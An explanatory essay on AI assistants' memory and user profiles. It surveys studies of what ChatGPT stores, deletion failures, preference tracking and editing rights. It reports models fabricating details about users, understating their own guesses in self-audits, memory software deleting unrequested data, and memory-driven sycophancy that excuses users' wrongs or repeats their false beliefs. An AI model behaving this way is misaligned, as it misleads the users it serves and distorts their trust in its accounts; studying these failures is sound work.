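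Turning memory off doesn't solve this. The old chats remain, and if Carol turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new entries from them. Claude, by contrast, never adds conversations held during a pause to its memory.

Deleting the chat alone isn't enough either, because in both ChatGPT and Claude an entry can remain after the chat that produced it is gone. Claude's earlier memory system removed deleted conversations from its summary, so long-time users could easily assume that the new one does too. If someone deletes only the entry, Claude can still search the chat.

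For *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026), the reporter told Gemini about having two cats, then typed an instruction to remove that fact. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it retained the fact that Ellis had made a change concerning cats. The test covered one fact, checked soon after its deletion, so it doesn't show how often deleted entries return weeks later.

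### What ChatGPT stored about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the memories ChatGPT saves about real people. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories through their legal right to a copy of their personal data and donated them. The histories record each time ChatGPT saved something to memory, so the researchers could match every memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

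ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a detected request from the user. Dash and colleagues looked for requests by searching the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found them in only 84 messages. This kind of search can miss an unusually worded request or wrongly count a phrase like "help me save money". But it would have to miss hundreds of requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT, not the user, usually decides what to store.

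The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the contents of each memory. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of memories, and data in the law's specially protected categories, which include health and religion, in 7%. About a third of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to store such information unless the user asked.

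The 28% is a rough figure. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 memories, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The legal definition may partly explain the disagreement, because it covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Under a strict reading, that could include nearly everything in a named person's account.

GPT-4o also labeled 52% of memories as containing psychological content, and its labels for this category matched the researchers' 93% of the time. Most of these memories were less intimate than the label suggests, because it covers any wish or preference as well as beliefs, emotions and intentions. "Wants to run a half-marathon" would count. Of the psychological memories, 73% contained a wish or preference, and only 14%, or about 7% of all memories, recorded an emotion. A few were very personal, such as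 one about a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

### How closely the memories matched the chats

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. The figure is easy to misread as an accuracy score. It comes from counting how many of the words in each memory also appear in the user's history, then averaging:

overlap = words in the memory that also appear in the history ÷ all words in the memory

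If Carol has typed "vegetarian recipes" and, at some point, the words "user" and "is", the memory "User is vegetarian" scores 100% even though it is false. The score rises as the researchers search more text. It averaged 47% against the triggering message alone, 63% with the user's earlier messages in the same conversation, and 84% with the full history. That history included earlier memories, so a mistake ChatGPT saved in March could count as support for the same mistake in May.

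A second test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. GPT-4o read each memory with the user's history and judged how well the text supported it:

| Judgement | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

Two researchers checked GPT-4o's judgements of 50 memories, ten from each point on its five-point scale, and agreed with it 93.7% of the time. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. Some memories judged unsupported may have been based on uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't see. For example, it rejected a memory of a user's name that had probably come from an uploaded CV.

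If we treat the 9% that were weakly supported or unsupported as errors, then by the earlier rule, editing would make a profile more accurate only if people fixed wrong entries at more than about ten times the rate at which they spoiled right ones.

The true error rate could be higher, though, because the researchers checked the memories against the chats, not with the users themselves. If a user pastes in someone else's question, a memory can match the text and still be wrong about the user.

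The audit also describes ChatGPT's older list of separate memories, not the newer summary. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, long-term accuracy on OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, a large improvement that still left about a quarter of the results wrong.

### What the chats held that the memories did not

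The conversations in the audit contained 22,971 messages from users, and fewer than one in ten produced a memory. To estimate what the others could reveal, Dash and colleagues trained open models to write memories in ChatGPT's style and ran them on thousands of messages. They then measured how much the new memories added:

information gain = 1 − average similarity to the closest stored memory

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, so new memories that only repeated the stored ones would score 0. The new memories scored about 0.46 against the stored ones, while ChatGPT's memories scored only about 0.1 against the new ones. The new memories therefore covered most of what ChatGPT had saved and added a good deal more. They also contained personal data slightly more often than ChatGPT's did, in 32% to 35% of cases.

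An assistant that reads past chats can draw on all of this material, even if its memory page lists only a few dozen facts.

Dash and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive facts out of the chats. Their tool, Attribution Shield, rewrites a message before the user sends it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on 36 messages, the researchers judged that ChatGPT's answers stayed useful about nine times in ten. This avoids having to track down copies of a fact later, but as with deletion, the assistant can't use the fact.

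### What models make up from three facts

A user might tell an assistant that she is a software engineer in Seattle, that she went rock climbing last weekend and that her cat knocked over her coffee. If she then asks it to describe her home, it might mention a modern, functional design, warm lighting and a few plants, although she has told it nothing about the place.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models do this. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented people, each with 15 attributes, such as a job, a diet and a pet. The researchers gave 12 models only three remarks from each person and set six tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, then picked out every claim the answers made about the person and sorted it into one of four groups:

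- **Grounded:** the claim restates something the person said.
- **Reasonable:** it goes one common-sense step further, such as "might be a night owl" for someone watching anime at 4 a.m.
- **Stereotype:** it relies on a group the person belongs to, such as a modern flat for a software engineer.
- **Fabricated:** nothing the person said supports it.

Sun and colleagues counted stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference. Across 143,616 claims, the models' over-inference rates averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Fabrications were three times as common as stereotypes.

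The task made more difference than the model:

| Task | Claims that restated a fact | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the person's home | 15% | 58% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12% | 48% |
| Say what stresses the person most | 22% | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26% | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 34% | 29% |
| Choose a birthday present | 40% | 27% |

A gift idea can be based on a hobby the person has mentioned, but a convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements. The models had none to work with, so they made some up.

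The judge's sorting seems dependable. A person who couldn't see its labels sorted 400 of the claims and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported. But a correct guess still counted as unsupported, so the 41.6% is not an error rate. The instructions also encouraged guessing by telling the models to be "specific and personalized". Some claims followed from the task itself. Telling someone who had asked for a weekend itinerary that they were planning a trip could count against the model, because the request wasn't among the three facts.

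### Why the two results are compatible

Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's memories stick closely to what people say, while Sun and colleagues found that language models invent 41.6% of their claims about a person. The two studies measured different things. Dash and colleagues compared entries that ChatGPT had selected for storage with months of conversation. Sun and colleagues examined answers to requests that nobody could fulfil from three facts without guessing. The 84% is also a word count, so the 41.6% is best compared with the 9% of memories that GPT-4o judged weakly supported or unsupported.

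MirageBench also asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts, and the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims as incorrect. Writing a memory is more like making that list than like describing a stranger's home. The models could tell fairly well what the evidence supported, but went far beyond it when a task called for more detail.

An assistant with an accurate profile can therefore still give an answer full of guesses. Suppose Carol corrects all five lines of her profile and asks for a letter supporting her application to be head of science. The letter praises her for mentoring new teachers and redesigning the chemistry course. Neither claim is in her profile, so she has nothing there to delete. The assistant made them up because letters of recommendation usually contain such claims.

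A user can read and cross out the claims about her that appear in an assistant's answer, but not a guess that shapes the answer without appearing in it. For example, if she asks for a weekend itinerary, the assistant might assume that she drives and leave out every place she could easily reach by train. MirageBench counts only claims that a judge can find in the text, so it gives little idea of how common these unstated assumptions are. Probes like TalkTuner's, which ordinary users don't have, can expose a few of them.

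Models guessed least when they could build on something the person had said, as with the birthday present, so a fuller profile might reduce guessing. Sun and colleagues always supplied three facts, so they didn't test whether ten would have been better. If more facts do help, Carol would gain more from adding that she doesn't drive than from refining the lines already in her profile.

### Whether models can catch their own guesses

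A company could ask its model to mark which statements about a user are guesses. Sun and colleagues tried this by having each of 12 models classify the claims in its own answers. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 43.1% that way. Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it by the judge's count (a rank correlation of −0.60). With so few models, the true relationship could be anywhere from strongly negative to about zero, but there is no sign that models reporting less over-inference do less of it.

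Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Given one answer with an above-average amount of over-inference for that model and one with less, the self-audit picked out the worse answer at least 75% of the time for eight of the 12 models, and 83% of the time for the best. Chance would be 50%. An assistant could use its own audit to decide which answers to check with the user. A "90% confident" label on a profile page would be much harder to interpret, because another company's model might label the same guess 60%.

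### How guesses build up

In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues also had models store their inferences in profiles of two invented people and update them after each of eight messages. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred entries after the first message to 125 after the eighth. At five seconds an entry, a user would need about ten minutes to check them all. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, kept about 15 entries but replaced most of them at each update.

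The five models that accumulated entries fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of them per round. This is partly because the models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But the researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5 had inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" for one person and kept that entry after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

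The pilot used only two invented people, too few to predict how a commercial product will behave. It still adds to the case for storing what people say separately from what the model infers, because otherwise the model can treat an old guess as a fact in a later answer.

### What a complete view would need

Sun and colleagues recommend labelling every entry as something the user stated, an inference with a link to its evidence, or a claim the model generated without evidence. An assistant should then treat inferences without linked evidence as hypotheses. The labels would help the assistant as well as the user, by giving it a reason not to rely on an unsupported entry such as "experienced investor".

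People also need to know which entries shaped a particular answer. ChatGPT can show a Sources list below an answer, with links to the chats, memories, files or emails that contributed, and Claude cites past chats when it refers to them. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor.

Even a full list of sources would show only what the software had looked up, not whether it affected the answer. The assistant could test that by answering again without the entry and comparing the two answers. If Carol gets the same walking route with and without "teaches chemistry", that entry didn't affect the route. Answering everything twice would be expensive, and answers vary a little by chance, so companies might offer the comparison only on request, or for advice about money and health.

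The assistant would have to state in its answer any assumptions that have no entry. "I've assumed you can drive" is short, and Carol can correct it immediately. People would soon stop reading a long list of assumptions under every answer, so the assistant should mention only those that would change its advice if they were wrong.

Links to sources would also make deletion more reliable. When Carol removed a line, the assistant could show her every chat, file and email behind it and offer to delete those too. If she wanted to keep the chats, the assistant would need a record to stop it from drawing the same conclusion again. For her diet, that record could be "not vegetarian". For her antidepressant, the note "do not remember that Carol takes an antidepressant" would preserve the fact she wanted removed, so she would have to delete the sources or trust the company to keep the note where the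 assistant can't repeat it.

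## Tests of how assistants behave when given a user profile

A profile entry helps only if the assistant uses it and gives a better answer as a result. Most leading models use entries that are clearly relevant, but they are worse at recognising when an old entry no longer applies. The memory software around them rarely removes a fact completely when a user asks. Profiles can also make answers worse. In several experiments, models given a profile excused more bad behaviour or repeated more of the user's mistakes, even when the profile was accurate.

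### How researchers test whether a model follows a preference

In a typical test, researchers give a model a preference, add some unrelated conversation, and then ask a question whose most obvious answer would ignore the preference. In one example from PrefEval, a set of these tests, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic Thai restaurants. Researchers then use another language model to judge whether the reply took the allergy into account. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) includes subtler tests, in which users reveal preferences only in passing or by commenting on an experience.

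Small models lose track of a preference quickly. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) put preferences in the prompt and then continued the conversation on other subjects. By the eighth turn, the models acknowledged the preference less than 20% of the time. The judge accepted any sign of awareness, so a reply could pass by mentioning a user's peanut allergy and still recommend satay. The figure may therefore overstate how often the models followed the preference.

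Huang and colleagues got more lasting results by changing some of the model's weights to build in the preference, and acknowledgement then stayed high for all ten turns. But nobody can read a preference in a model's weights, so the company would have to keep a written copy for the user and update the weights whenever the user changed that copy.

The models that Huang's team list have only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones do much better, at least in short conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories and asked 100 questions that called for one or more of them. An answer that used only some of the relevant memories counted as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro on 4%, GPT-5.2 on 23% and Llama 4 Maverick on 59%. Following a clear and relevant line in a profile is no longer the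 main difficulty for the best of these models.

### When a preference changes

Detecting that a preference has changed is harder for a model. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated chat for each of 360 invented users. One of them likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model later has to pick the reply that suits her from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

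The best of 25 models answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores understate the models' ability because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the chat history. Outdated preferences explain only a small part of the difficulty. Models were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and they chose the old preference in 29.2% of the wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly across the options.

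A smaller test on 200 of the questions bears more directly on editing. It used two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon:

| What the model had to work from | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months of chat | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
| Those conversations plus one sentence from the user stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

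The models did worse with notes they had written themselves and better when the user stated a changed preference in one sentence. This is some of the best evidence for letting people write in their own profiles, although the sentence appeared in the conversation and not on a profile page. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well. Even after the user had stated the change, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time.

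Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to see how often preferences change in real life. Participants rated six preferences that a planned experience might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A profile that was accurate when written can therefore be out of date within weeks.

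### When a user asks an assistant to forget

Deletion is hard to test because a system that never stored a fact will appear to have forgotten it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using two versions of each of 50 invented chat histories. In one, the user asks the assistant to forget something, and in the other, small talk replaces the request. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers that fact in the version with small talk.

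They gave 135 of these requests to six memory systems, and to models that had the whole history in their prompt. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact, even when asked five kinds of trick question, such as role play. It also had to remember three unrelated facts and, for most requests, learn a new fact of the same type. The best system passed for two of the 135 requests, and most passed for none.

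That standard is demanding, but the six memory systems also did badly when asked about the fact directly, answering between 7% and 41% of those questions as the user would have wanted. The simplest system could not delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as another memory. Another, LangMem, deleted things nobody had asked it to, including a user's street address.

Replacing a fact worked much better. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. This seems to conflict with HEAMS, in which systems made almost none of the requested changes. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues counted a replacement as successful if the answer gave the new value, but the old value often remained and appeared in answers to trick questions.

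If Carol corrects the assistant about her diet in a chat, "I eat meat" will therefore probably work better than "forget that I'm vegetarian". If the old entry stays in the system, it does her little harm as long as the assistant uses the new one. She can't do the same with the entry about her antidepressant, because she has no new fact to replace it with.

When a user deletes an item, information derived from it may remain. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes an interface that deletes the item a user can see but leaves summaries made from it. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a more thorough method that removes both the user's remark and the assistant's reply from the model's memory, since the reply often repeats the information. The model then disclosed fewer deleted facts than when it was only told to forget them, though an attacker could still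 detect that some records had existed.

These experiments used research software, and most relied on requests in conversation, not on the delete button of a company's own profile page.

### What a profile does to personal advice

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. A language model condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in all ten cases, so the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't at least hint that the person was at fault.

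| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |

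For three of the models, a short profile had a far larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Some models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user.

In the two models that the researchers checked, a better understanding of the student's personality made no significant difference to how readily the model took the student's side. This suggests that editing a profile may not cure sycophancy. If Carol corrected every line of her profile and then asked whether she had been unfair to a colleague, the assistant might still make the same excuses for her. The GPT-5.1 result is more encouraging because it shows that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

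### When the profile records a mistaken belief

GPT-5.2 did much worse when its memories contained a false belief about the very question it had to answer. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals. They ran the conversations through three commercial memory systems and then asked the model the related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had otherwise got right:

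| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The moral questions came from scenarios on which most people agree, so the model's answers weren't merely tactful responses to matters of opinion. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how memory systems condense a conversation. If a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it, the system may store the claim without the correction.

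Two other findings favor editable profiles, because they show that the text of a memory can improve answers as well as worsen them. When the simulated users accepted that they had been wrong, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0 and from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS. Accurate memories turned 72% to 87% of wrong answers on moral questions into right ones, and 38% to 43% of those on science and medicine.

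But people can retract only a belief they know to be false. Suppose Carol's profile contains the line "Believes antibiotics shorten a cold". If she does believe it, the line is accurate, so she has no reason to change it. She would need the assistant to tell her that the belief is mistaken, and an edit box doesn't help with that.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with ordinary facts in *MemSyco-Bench*. They gave three models factual questions preceded by a plausible but false memory, such as learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Accuracy fell in all three models, with the largest drop in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2%.

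*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors spread to the person asking. Small language models acted as students and questioned larger models, the teachers, about 100 facts the students didn't know. When the teacher had access to a user's chat history, the students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average. Real students might be more sceptical or check a surprising answer elsewhere. The teachers were also open models much smaller than today's leading assistants.

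PersistBench reports far worse results, with a median sycophancy failure rate of almost 98% across its 18 models. Pulipaka's team used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The figure therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but not how often it appears in everyday use. One common failure was deferring to a user's claimed expertise, which is how Carol's "experienced investor" line could seriously harm her.

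### Whether people prefer answers that use their profile

Even an accurate and honest answer can be too personal. Carol may not want her job mentioned when she asks for a bread recipe. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT histories, which they could edit before submitting. They then compared pairs of answers to their past questions, without being told which answer was generated using their memories.

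| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People were roughly evenly split between personalised and impersonal answers unless the model forced in personal details, in which case they tended to prefer the impersonal answer. Preferences also varied by model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the personalised answers from Claude Opus 5 by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred the impersonal answers over those from Gemini 3.1 Pro by 59.5% to 30.7%.

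The researchers selected pairs in which the memories had made a large difference, so these percentages don't apply to every question. They also didn't compare edited profiles with unedited ones. Still, letting people correct their profiles wasn't enough to make them like the results, and an assistant also has to judge when not to use the profile.

### Attempts to teach models better use of memory

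The simplest remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only those whose wording was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, and irrelevant memories stopped affecting the answers. But the model then failed on 97% of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20%, because it hardly ever saw the profile.

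An instruction refined by trial and error, which told the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as fact, gave a better balance. Bensal's team also reduced sycophancy substantially by storing the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange, without making the system worse at recalling facts. These changes are easy to make, and they address the cause because the memory keeps the assistant's correction together with the user's mistake.

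Sun's team instead changed the model's activations as it answered. Their software compares the activations with and without the user's history:

shift = activations with history − activations without history

A probe, like those in TalkTuner, estimates the risk that the user's history is distorting a factual answer. If the risk is above a set threshold, the simplest version subtracts the history's effect on the model's activations, so the model answers as though it had no history. Gentler versions make graded adjustments to the activations. The method raised a combined score for personal and factual questions by more than 50% on average, though only in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

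*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers can use these predictions to train an assistant. The model compares the answers on 12 features, such as length and whether they make unjustified assumptions about the user. It multiplies each difference by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability using the same formula as TalkTuner's probes.

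It predicted people's clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a language model asked to judge directly. People who judged again three days later matched their own earlier clear choices only 73.9% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Existing automatic judges were also strongly biased towards personalised answers. One version of the language-model judge chose the personalised answer in 67.2% of cases, while people chose it in 45.0%. Training an assistant on such a judge would teach it to bring up the user's profile too often.

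Nobody has yet used the new reward model to train an assistant, so its effect on sycophancy and accuracy is unknown. One reason for caution is that the two features that counted most in an answer's favour were extra headings and greater length. A more important reason is that people often like to hear that they are right, so a model trained only on their preferences might learn to stop mentioning Carol's job in bread recipes but still take her side in every quarrel.

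### Two edits to one profile

Suppose Carol replaces "is vegetarian" in her profile with "eats meat, but cooks vegetarian food when her brother visits". She also adds that she wants an assistant that "agrees with my politics".

The first edit serves her stated wishes and her considered interests without sacrificing honesty or fairness. The tests suggest it will probably work, since models respond well to a plain statement and replacing information succeeds more often than deleting it. If the assistant now suggests a roast chicken, she can see at once that the edit worked. The worst likely result is that the assistant mentions her brother too often.

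The second edit serves her stated wishes but perhaps none of her other interests. Suppose she asks whether her party's tax cut would pay for itself, and the evidence suggests it wouldn't. An assistant that follows the line has to mislead her. If she plans to repeat the claim to a sceptical colleague or base her vote on it, she would want to know the truth.

An assistant may lean toward Carol's political views even if she only describes them and never asks for agreement. Jain's participants rated how closely a model's explanations of ten American policy issues matched their own views. They rated the match as closer when the model had correctly inferred those views from their conversations. The effect was modest, at up to half a point on a four-point scale, but it means an assistant might be less likely to tell Carol what she wants to hear if it guesses her politics wrong.

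Carol could object that adults are free to buy a partisan newspaper, and that an assistant should respect the same choice. That is a reasonable argument for letting the assistant use the line to choose examples she will like, help her write a leaflet for her party, or set out the best case for the tax cut while making clear that this is what it is doing. But unlike a newspaper reader, who sees the masthead every morning, Carol may have forgotten by spring that she wrote the line in November. She may then take the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation that she is right.

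The assistant should follow the diet edit whenever food comes up. It should let the politics edit affect its emphasis and tone, but not its account of the facts. It should tell her this when she adds the line.

### Entries that people shouldn't be able to change freely

A few profile entries, most clearly age, exist partly to restrain the user. If an assistant treats someone as a child, it may refuse sexual or violent role play and take more care with topics like dieting and self-harm. If users could edit their age, a 14-year-old could remove that protection with one click by changing the entry to 25, and the teenagers most eager to do this may be the ones who most need the protection.

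Providers that estimate age generally infer it from signs such as how someone uses their account, and apply the stricter settings if the person seems to be under 18 or the provider can't tell. An adult who has been misjudged can challenge the estimate with evidence, typically an identity document or a selfie from which software estimates their age. Research on learner models would class this kind of challenge as persuasion rather than editing.

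Free editing would work badly here, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 users, 100 are under 18, and an age estimate correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 adults. A third of the flagged accounts then belong to adults, which would normally be a strong argument for an edit button. If all 45 adults used it, they would fix 45 errors. But if half of the 90 flagged children also claimed to be adults, they would create 45 new ones. The new errors would be more serious, because a child with an adult's settings may come to harm, while the misflagged adults were mostly just inconvenienced.

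Asking for evidence also creates problems. To correct their age in a profile, an adult has to submit a selfie or a passport, which is far more sensitive than the age itself. Some people have no suitable document, and others will sensibly refuse to upload one. A selfie check can also repeat the original mistake if the adult looks young. Providers can limit these problems by accepting more than one kind of proof and deleting the evidence after checking it.

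They can also ask for evidence only when a change would remove a protection. Anyone should be able to tell the assistant that they are 15 and get the stricter settings immediately, because a false claim would do little harm. The same rule would suit claims of expertise. Carol should be free to delete "experienced investor", but adding it shouldn't turn off the warning about putting all her savings into one fund.

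Other entries protect people besides the user. If a user has asked how to track a former partner's phone, a note of that request might lead the assistant to be careful with later questions about the same person. Letting the user erase the note would remove that protection. But software can easily misread such a request, which might have come from a novelist or someone who feared being tracked. The user should normally be able to see that a restriction exists and ask a person to review it, even if the provider withholds details that would help someone bypass it.

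Few profile entries should require proof before the user can change them, because a company could describe almost anything as protective to avoid giving up control. An entry about a nut allergy protects the user, but the user knows better than any system whether they have one, so a prompt asking "Are you sure?" is enough to catch a slip. Requiring proof makes sense only when the user has a motive to get the entry wrong and the mistake could seriously hurt a child or another person.
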